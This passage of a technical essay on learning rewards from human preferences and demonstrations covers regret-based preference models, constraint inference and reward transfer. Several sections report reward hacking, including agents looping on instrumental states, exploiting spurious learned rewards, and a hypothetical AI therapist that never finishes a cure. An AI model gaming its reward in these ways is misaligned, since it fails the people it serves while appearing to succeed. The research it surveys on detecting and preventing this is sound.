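
where $V^*$ is the best return available from a state. The start is worth $20 - 10 = 10$. The first clip ends 8 minutes from the office, where the value is 12, so its regret is $10 - (-2 + 12) = 0$. The second ends 12 minutes away, where the value is 8, and its regret is $10 - (-2 + 8) = 4$. The tie came from the model of how people compare clips.

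Knox and colleagues prove that if a person compares segments by regret, unlimited comparisons identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the real one. A segment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the segments the person ranks highest show which actions are optimal in each state. If two actions tie for the best, both appear in these top segments. The proof doesn't require noise in the answers, but it assumes that the person has no preference between segments with equal regret. It guarantees only the optimal policies, not the size of the reward.

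They also show that sums of rewards can fail to identify the optimal policies in three situations.

- The answers contain no noise. Suppose a gamble has even chances of winning $r$ and losing 10, and the safe option gives 0. People who compare sums rank the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss, whether $r$ is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only at 11.
- Tasks can end at different times. Adding 2 to every minute's reward raises the sums of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the comparisons stay the same. But each minute of the commuter's walk now has a reward of $+1$, and the best policy is never to arrive.
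- The segments have only one step. The comparisons then contain no information about the discount factor, which can determine what is optimal.

To test whether regret or summed rewards better describes people's preferences, Knox and colleagues taught participants the rewards of a delivery game on a grid and asked them to compare short segments. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed rewards, compared with 0.69 for guessing at random. The models gave people's actual answers a typical probability of roughly 57 and 54 per cent, so neither predicted individual answers well. Regret still led to nearly optimal behaviour more often with small sets of answers, although both models succeeded with large sets.

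Regret is the better default for questions about behaviour, but it requires people to recognise good decisions. A newcomer to town who does not know that a street is a dead end may prefer the clip that leads into it, and the algorithm will infer that the newcomer likes dead ends.

### Teaching people how to answer

Researchers can try to make people's answers fit the model instead of changing the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues used a similar delivery game to test three ways to change how participants turned a reward into answers, without changing the reward itself.

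Showing people each segment's regret or summed reward moved their answers towards the corresponding model. About 40 people took part in each condition, and both effects were significant at the 1 per cent level. But the display requires the true reward, which an observer is trying to find, so the experiment only demonstrates that people can be influenced.

Training people to calculate one of the two measures also moved their answers significantly, with 10 people in each condition. In a second game with different rewards, people trained on summed rewards still followed that model more closely than untrained people did, but people trained on regret did not follow the regret model more closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game was too tiring, and those participants did report more trouble concentrating. Untrained people were also fairly close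 to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

Rewording the question is the easiest method but had the weakest effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards summed rewards, but asking which path reflected better decision-making did not significantly change how well answers agreed with regret. In a version of the game with random events, neither of two reworded questions had a significant effect in the intended direction. These groups had only 9 or 10 people each, so small effects could easily have gone unnoticed.

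How well the answers fit the model can be a misleading measure of such methods. In the original game, people trained on summed rewards gave answers that matched the model much better than untrained people's did, but the rewards learned from their answers led to worse behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of summed rewards, which can leave the reward undetermined even when answers match the model closely.

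It is also uncertain whether the method would work for tastes. The researchers had taught the participants the game's reward and could check the results against it, but nobody can check a commuter's liking for quiet this way. If training makes the commuter concentrate on minutes, their answers may become more consistent because the commuter has stopped considering the music.

### Adding a few words to a demonstration

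People can also say what matters while they demonstrate. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines demonstrations on a robot arm with short instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". A large language model is given the instruction and a description of the situation, and returns a list of the relevant features, called a mask. During training, the algorithm randomly changes the irrelevant features and penalises any resulting change in the learned reward.

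The penalty is soft so that the demonstrations can outweigh an incorrect mask. Deleting the features marked irrelevant would make the method depend on every mask being right.

Instructions can be ambiguous too. If someone says only "Stay away", the method uses a language model to compare the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggest what the person was avoiding. If several explanations fit, the method keeps each as a separate training example. Hwang and colleagues report that, in simulation and on a real robot, the method performed up to 15 per cent better than earlier methods that use language, with up to 4.7 times less data.

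The commuter could settle the tie between the quiet shop and the post box just by saying "I like it quiet", without anyone having to build a new route. But people leave things out. If the commuter also posts a letter every morning but doesn't mention it, the mask may mark the post box as irrelevant, and the algorithm will attribute the value of both to the quiet shop.

Exact ties can disrupt the step that clarifies vague instructions. At $d = 0$ both routes are shortest paths, so the planner may return either as its reference. If it returns route B, the commuter's walk matches the reference and the language model has no deviation to explain. If it returns route A, the same walk looks like a deliberate choice. A clear instruction avoids this problem, but a mask records only that noise matters. The observer still needs to see a choice involving a longer detour, or ask about one, to learn how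 many extra minutes the commuter would walk for quiet.

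## Deciding whether to act on the learned reward

Suppose the observer now knows that quiet is worth between 1 and 6 minutes to the commuter. A robot that plans the morning walk could use this to choose a longer but quieter route. Before it does, someone has to decide how many minutes it may add for quiet, and whether the range of 1 to 6 is narrow enough to plan with.

### Accepting or rejecting a preference

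In their poster, Tripathi and colleagues sort a person's reward, $R_{\text{Human}}$, into one of three classes. It is identical if the person agrees with the task reward, admissible if the person disagrees but their policy still meets a baseline for success, and inadmissible if their policy falls below that baseline. The baseline is a lower bound on the total task reward, but the poster doesn't give its value.

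If we set the baseline at 8, taking route B is admissible at $d = 1$, where the task return is 9, but inadmissible at $d = 3$, where it is 7, even though the commuter likes quiet equally on both mornings. Admissibility is judged for a policy in one environment, so the observer has to work it out again whenever the map changes. It also doesn't depend on the commuter's reasons, so taking B at $d = 1$ is admissible even if the commuter chose it after misreading the map.

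Tripathi bases the bound on the randomness of the task. The procedure runs the optimal policy many times and records the returns. The acceptable range extends from the best return down to the value that keeps 95 per cent of the runs inside. The procedure then uses IRL to recover a reward from the person's demonstrations, trains a policy on that reward with reinforcement learning, and runs this policy many times to get a second distribution of returns. Tripathi accepts the person's policy if this distribution lies inside the range and rejects it if it lies outside. If the two partly overlap, the robot learns only from the runs that fall inside.

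### Five staged users

Tripathi tried the rule in two simulations. The first is a five-by-five grid where moves sometimes slip at random. The game ends on reaching the goal, which gives 20, or hitting a bomb, which gives $-3$. A cell between two walls gives an optional reward of 1, the first row is lava at $-1$ per cell, and every step has a penalty. The second is a three-lane motorway with randomly behaving traffic and noise in the vehicles' movements. The reward is higher for a suitable speed, a safe distance and few lane changes, with 10 more for lasting 30 steps without a collision.

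| Task | User | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | reaches the goal but misses the optional 1 | accepted |
| Grid | hits the bomb | rejected |
| Grid | takes a longer path, sometimes collecting both rewards | accepted in part |
| Driving | speeds, follows too closely, overtakes often and crashes | rejected |
| Driving | sometimes speeds or follows too closely, but does not crash | accepted in part |

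For the third grid user, Tripathi then learned a policy from the acceptable runs alone, and this policy avoided the risky path around the bomb. In the driving task, keeping only the acceptable runs also eliminated the policy's collisions.

Tripathi staged these types of user behaviour, using keyboard controls for the driving, and the thesis does not mention recruiting participants. None of the five cases has a user choosing by preference between exactly tied options. The user who misses the optional reward of 1 comes closest, but that choice gives up reward, and the thesis doesn't explain it. The experiments therefore show that the rule can separate crashes from successes, but not whether it can detect a preference.

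### A bound that moves with the noise

The rule gives odd results for the commuter. If walking times never vary, every run of the optimal policy returns exactly 10 and the range shrinks to that single value. Route B is then acceptable only if $d = 0$, and even six extra seconds rule it out. A commuter who ignores a one-minute difference therefore fails the test, even though the tie-breaker account was supposed to accommodate this behavior.

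Now suppose that traffic lights make the return from route A vary normally around 10, with a standard deviation of 2 in one city and 0.5 in another. A one-sided 95 per cent cut-off lies 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, at $10 - 3.3 = 6.7$ in the first city and $10 - 0.8 = 9.2$ in the second. If a two-minute detour is judged by its average return, it is acceptable in the first city and unacceptable in the second. Yet the commuter loses two minutes on average in both cities, and the traffic lights don't affect how much quiet is worth.

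Filtering individual runs makes this worse. If the standard deviation is 2 on both routes and the commuter takes B at $d = 2$, about 74 per cent of their mornings return more than 6.7. The filter keeps these and discards the rest, although the commuter made the same decision every time and only their luck with the lights differed. If a driver overtakes dangerously and crashes on one run in ten, the filter would keep the other nine, which contain the same overtaking, and a machine that learned from those nine would have no evidence of the danger.

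Tripathi considers the bound very strict and would like to relax it. Tripathi would also like to set thresholds for separate features, because a limit on the total return can be applied only to complete runs. A looser percentage would not help much. At 99 per cent, the deterministic range is still a single point and the noisy range allows a loss of 4.7.

### A fixed slack

Measuring the slack in units of expected task reward avoids the dependence on noise. With $\delta = 2$, the robot may take route B in either city if the detour is at most two minutes. Someone still has to choose $\delta$, and the right value depends on who bears the loss.

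If the delay affects only the commuter, there is no reason to set a limit below $w$, because the commuter would willingly accept a delay of that length for the quiet. If colleagues have to wait for the commuter, their preferences count too, and $\delta$ is the longest delay they will tolerate. The robot should then take B only if $d \leq w$, so that the quiet is worth the walk, and $d \leq \delta$, so that the colleagues accept the delay.

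The expected loss from an option can be small even when the option carries a small chance of disaster. If a quiet lane has a one in 10,000 risk of an accident that lowers the reward by 1,000, the expected loss is 0.1, well within the slack. If nobody would accept that trade, a designer can forbid the lane with a hard constraint, which removes it before expected rewards are compared.

### Constraints learned from demonstrations

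Designers may not know all the constraints, so some researchers infer them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known reward and ask which prohibitions would best explain why people do not behave as that reward predicts. In the maximum-entropy model that they use, forbidding some paths makes the remaining ones more probable. The best constraint set $C$ is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing anything a demonstrator did:

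$$C^* = \arg\max_C P(\text{paths that } C \text{ forbids}) \quad \text{such that } C \text{ forbids no demonstration.}$$

If $C$ can be any set, the solution forbids everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints one at a time, each on a single state, action or feature. They stop when the next constraint would reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the observed and predicted distributions of paths by less than a threshold, which they set to 0.1.

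In a simulated nine-by-nine grid, a lower threshold or fewer demonstrations led to more false constraints. The method also missed a real constraint, a ban on moving diagonally up and left, because that move would have been rare even without the ban. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle in the middle of a room. The method found the obstacle but also inferred three constraints that did not exist.

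This method can mistake a tie for a rule. At $d = 0$ the model predicts routes A and B equally often. If the commuter takes B on a single morning, the KL divergence from the prediction is $\log 2 = 0.69$, and forbidding the loud shop reduces it to zero. That reduction is well above 0.1, so the method would infer a prohibition from one arbitrary choice. The robot would then walk half an hour to the quiet shop when the loud one is next door. Obeying a supposed rule is good evidence for it only if the demonstrator gives something up to obey, as when they take a longer path around an obstacle.

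The method can also easily miss a real constraint. It learns a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so one driver who exceeds the speed limit once can prevent it from learning the limit. Scobee and Sastry hoped to relax this requirement. Later work has extended the approach in other ways. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from their likelihood, and *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) applies the method to continuous movement, including a pendulum. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a version in which a penalty on the number of constraints offsets the gain in likelihood.

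Inferred constraints are ambiguous for the same reason as inferred rewards. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) defines a feasible constraint set and proposes two ways of exploring an environment that provably limit how many samples the inference needs. But more samples of the environment cannot show whether the commuter avoids the loud shop out of taste or because of a rule. Finding that out requires observing the commuter on a morning when avoiding the shop is very inconvenient.

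### When the ambiguity does no harm

An observer who cannot identify the reward may still know what to do. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the ambiguity set and $E'$ the environment where the robot will work. The ambiguity is harmless if at least one policy is optimal under every reward in the set:

$$\bigcap_{R \in \mathcal{F}} \mathrm{OPT}(E', R) \neq \varnothing.$$

For any $w$ between 1 and 6, route B is best at $d = 0.5$ and route A is best at $d = 8$. The best route depends on $w$ only when the detour is between 1 and 6 minutes.

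The rewards that fit the demonstrations do not need to agree on every tie for the observer to choose safely. If a commuter who maximises exactly takes B at $d = 0$, the observer cannot tell whether the commuter prefers B or is indifferent, but B is optimal for every $w$ that fits, so it is a safe choice for the same walk.

Under the two noisy models that Skalse and Abate analyse, the rewards that fit agree on the ranking of all policies, but only for the environment and discount factor of the demonstrations. When either changes, some of the differences between fitting rewards begin to matter. For a robot that maximises exactly:

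| Difference between two rewards | New transition probabilities | New discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | harmless | harmless |
| Potential shaping | harmless | can change the best policy |
| Moving reward between next states | can change the best policy | harmless |
| Values of worse options | can change the best policy | can change the best policy |

The three routes that return 10, 7 and 4 illustrate the last row. A learned reward that raises the 4 to 9 still fits an exact maximiser's behaviour perfectly while the best route is open. If roadworks close that route, the robot takes the one that actually returns 4 instead of the one that returns 7.

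Moving reward between next states is riskier. In the earlier example, a school party fills the quiet shop on 20 per cent of mornings, and the commuter values going there at 3 on average. A reward of 3 whether the shop is quiet or full has this average, but so does a reward of 103 for finding it quiet and $-397$ for finding it full, since $0.8 \times 103 - 0.2 \times 397 = 3$. If parties now come on 21 per cent of mornings, the average under the first reward stays at 3, while the average under the second drops to $-2$ and the robot avoids the shop.

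This is why Skalse and Abate can prove that no guarantee holds after even a tiny change in the transition probabilities. The same is true for the discount factor, where a large enough shaping term can outweigh everything else. If the potential at the quiet shop is 100, raising $\gamma$ from $0.9$ to $0.99$ lowers the value of going there by 9.

These are worst cases, and they rely on rewards few people would find plausible, such as one in which a school party reduces a commuter's happiness by the equivalent of 397 minutes. Guarantees are possible under narrower assumptions. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a reward learned from two experts in sufficiently different environments transfers to any transition probabilities, while one learned from a single expert transfers to small changes in those probabilities.

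Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose environments for demonstrations. They judge a learned reward by the largest loss it causes in any available environment. Their algorithm first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate, then requests demonstrations wherever one would reveal most about the parts of the reward that remain uncertain. After $n$ rounds, the bound on the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, regardless of the number of environments. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The proof assumes that the expert's randomness is known and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions, which excludes the school party trick. If the expert is not quite optimal, the guarantee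 loosens in proportion to the expert's suboptimality.

### A four-minute detour

One morning the quiet route, B, is four minutes longer than A. The commuter has previously taken B at $d = 1$ and A at $d = 6$, so $w$ lies between 1 and 6 if they maximise reward exactly. Route A is worth 10 to them and route B is worth $6 + w$.

The regret from choosing A is $w - 4$ if $w$ is above 4, so at most 2 minutes. The regret from choosing B is $4 - w$ if $w$ is below 4, so at most 3. If every value of $w$ between 1 and 6 is equally likely, the average losses are

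$$\int_4^6 \frac{w-4}{5}\,dw = 0.4 \quad \text{for A}, \qquad \int_1^4 \frac{4-w}{5}\,dw = 0.9 \quad \text{for B}.$$

| Rule | Takes B when | At $d = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best average value, $w$ uniform | $d < 3.5$ | A |
| Smallest worst-case regret | $d < 3.5$ | A |
| Best worst-case value | $d < 1$ | A |
| Ask the commuter | the commuter says yes | depends on the answer |
| Keep to demonstrated behaviour | $d \leq 1$ | no demonstration to follow |

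Averaging and worst-case regret agree here only because the uniform distribution is symmetric. If the observer thinks that $w$ is probably below 2, averaging would favor A at $d = 3$, while the regret rule would still favor B. Averaging uses the observer's beliefs about $w$, so it can lead to the wrong choice if they are mistaken. The regret rule needs no probabilities, but it is sensitive to the ends of the range, which one careless choice by the commuter can move.

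The regret rule can do better if the robot randomises. Taking B with a probability of 40 per cent limits the expected loss to 1.2 minutes (40 per cent of 3 if $w = 1$, and 60 per cent of 2 if $w = 6$), though the commuter might reasonably find randomising absurd. The rule based only on the worst possible value is too cautious for choosing between coffee shops, since it gives up quiet at any detour longer than a minute. It suits decisions in which the worst case is serious harm.

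Choosing A loses 0.4 minutes on average, so a question that settles $w$ saves at most that much. If answering takes the commuter half a minute, the robot should not ask for just one morning. If the detour will last for a month of 20 working days, the answer could save up to 8 minutes, so the robot should ask. The best question also depends on the decision. Asking about a 3.5-minute detour halves the range of $w$ but leaves an average loss of 0.025 minutes, because a commuter who says yes may have a $w$ between 3.5 and 4, whereas asking about a 4-minute detour leaves no loss. If the commuter's own valuation is an interval that includes 4, they may answer that they don't know, and then neither route is a mistake.

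In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) argues for asking, using the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. The genie could have asked, "are you really sure? even food?" Van Roy recommends learning about the reward while acting, and asking when uncertainty about it creates a large risk. By that standard, the risk of Midas turning his daughter to gold justifies interrupting someone with a question, while the coffee probably doesn't.

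Keeping to demonstrated behaviour is cautious only where there are demonstrations to follow, and there are none at $d = 4$. A robot that copied the nearest example would take A because 4 is closer to 6 than to 1, which is not a good reason to choose A. Copying also scales badly. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of predicting drivers' routes through a road network. With 1,000 junctions and four roads out of each, copied policies for every destination need four million numbers in total, while a reward needs 4,000.

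### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

A learned reward can fit every choice a person made and still lead a robot to go in circles. People often choose a step because of what it leads to, but an algorithm may assign reward to the step itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state problem to show how much damage this can do.

From the common state, which has a reward of 0, an agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. It then reaches the instrumental state, which has a reward of $-1$. From there it can stay, or move to the terminal goal, which has a large reward $M$ and leads straight back to the common state. The best policy always moves, for an average reward per step of

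$$\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}.$$

With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is about 0.19. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 1 instead of $-1$ in the instrumental state. Under this reward, staying there forever earns 1 per step and moving on earns about 0.21. The robot therefore stays, and its average true reward is $-1$, the worst possible.

Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing any fixed share, however small, of a state's value (the rewards that a person expects to follow from it) into its reward makes the robot get stuck if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. They also show how a standard algorithm produces this mixture. The algorithm assumes that people compare short clips only by the rewards in them. If people also count the value of where the clips end, then with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the learned reward equals the value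 function plus a constant.

Potential shaping avoids this trap because it subtracts the reward for entering a state when the robot leaves. Otherwise, a robot that learned a reward of 5 for entering the quiet shop could keep collecting it by walking in and out. For the same reason, the advantage of an action, meaning how much worse it is than the best one, is a safe reward in theory. When outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, the advantage equals the task reward shaped with each state's value as the potential. However, Marklund and colleagues note that agents did poorly in earlier experiments where the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

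The theorem about slight mixing covers only the three-state problem. Trouble seems likely in other problems where, as in that one, the agent cannot return often to the states with high reward but can return often to states that are valuable only for what they lead to. Both conditions held when Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on learned rewards for Atari games in 2018. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist that keeps a patient practising short exercises and never finishes the cure.

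A better model of choice can reduce the problem. Van Roy describes one that learns the reward and the value function together, so it can assign one number to how pleasant a shop is and another to its being on the way to work. The observer can also offer the commuter a visit to the quiet shop on a morning off. Someone who values the shop only as a source of coffee for work will decline.

### Training a new agent on the reward

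Researchers usually judge a learned reward by the agent trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) instead froze the reward and trained new agents on it from scratch. They had learned the rewards from simulated comparisons between clips, so they could score every agent by the true reward.

McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, from one million to eight million steps in total. With more training, the original agent performed better, but new agents trained on the learned reward performed worse. They suspect that a skilled agent produces mostly good clips, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy behaviour that every new agent starts with.

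A second environment had two rooms joined by a doorway, with a reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, and the reward model sometimes gave a spuriously high reward there. Some new agents sought out that spurious reward and earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the original, probably because the models' errors partly cancelled. The original agents performed about the same with one model or five, so the researchers could not have detected the problem from those agents' scores. Both tasks were simple, and McKinney and colleagues caution that the remedies may not work at a larger scale.

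Sapora and colleagues later found the same weakness in rewards learned from demonstrations. They report that a new agent trained on a reward recovered by modern deep-learning methods often falls far short of the expert, even in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. Older methods retrained the agent fully after each change to the reward. Newer ones save time by training it only a little, so the final reward isn't guaranteed to work for an agent trained from scratch. Averaging several reward models, resetting the agent at random and using a more stable training objective all helped.

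Other results are mixed. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), new agents performed well when the reward model also encoded how the environment behaves, but their performance was inconsistent when it didn't. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that new agents were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose task, performance deteriorated when the new agents trained for much longer than the agents used during the repair.

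*CriticHack* (2026) reports a related failure on real robots, in a drawer task with policies trained on a learned visual reward. Before this training, the policies succeeded in 13 of 120 trials and failed by handling the wrong object in 10. Afterwards, they succeeded in 21 but handled the wrong object in 29. With a modified reward, they succeeded in 22 and wrong-object failures fell to 13. The two rewards would seem about equally good if only successes were counted.

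Retraining can check the part of a reward that scores the task, but there is no independent score for the value of quiet, so the commuter has to check that by trying the walks the new agent plans.

### A checklist for a learned reward

1. Write down the task reward, who bears the loss when the robot gives some of it up, and how much they will accept. List separately any harm that no preference can justify.
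2. Find out which cap, prior or value of $\beta$ the algorithm used, and see whether the recommended action changes with a different one.
3. Look for a policy that is optimal under every reward that still fits, in the place where the robot will work. If there is one, use it.
4. If there is none, work out the regret of each option and compare it with the cost of a question. Count how often the decision will recur.
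5. Note every difference between the demonstrations and the intended use, including transition probabilities, discount factor and available options.
6. Check whether an agent could collect the reward repeatedly without finishing the task.
7. Train several new agents from scratch, for longer than the original one, and count their kinds of failure as well as their successes.
8. Let the person reject the result, and treat a rejection as new evidence about the reward.
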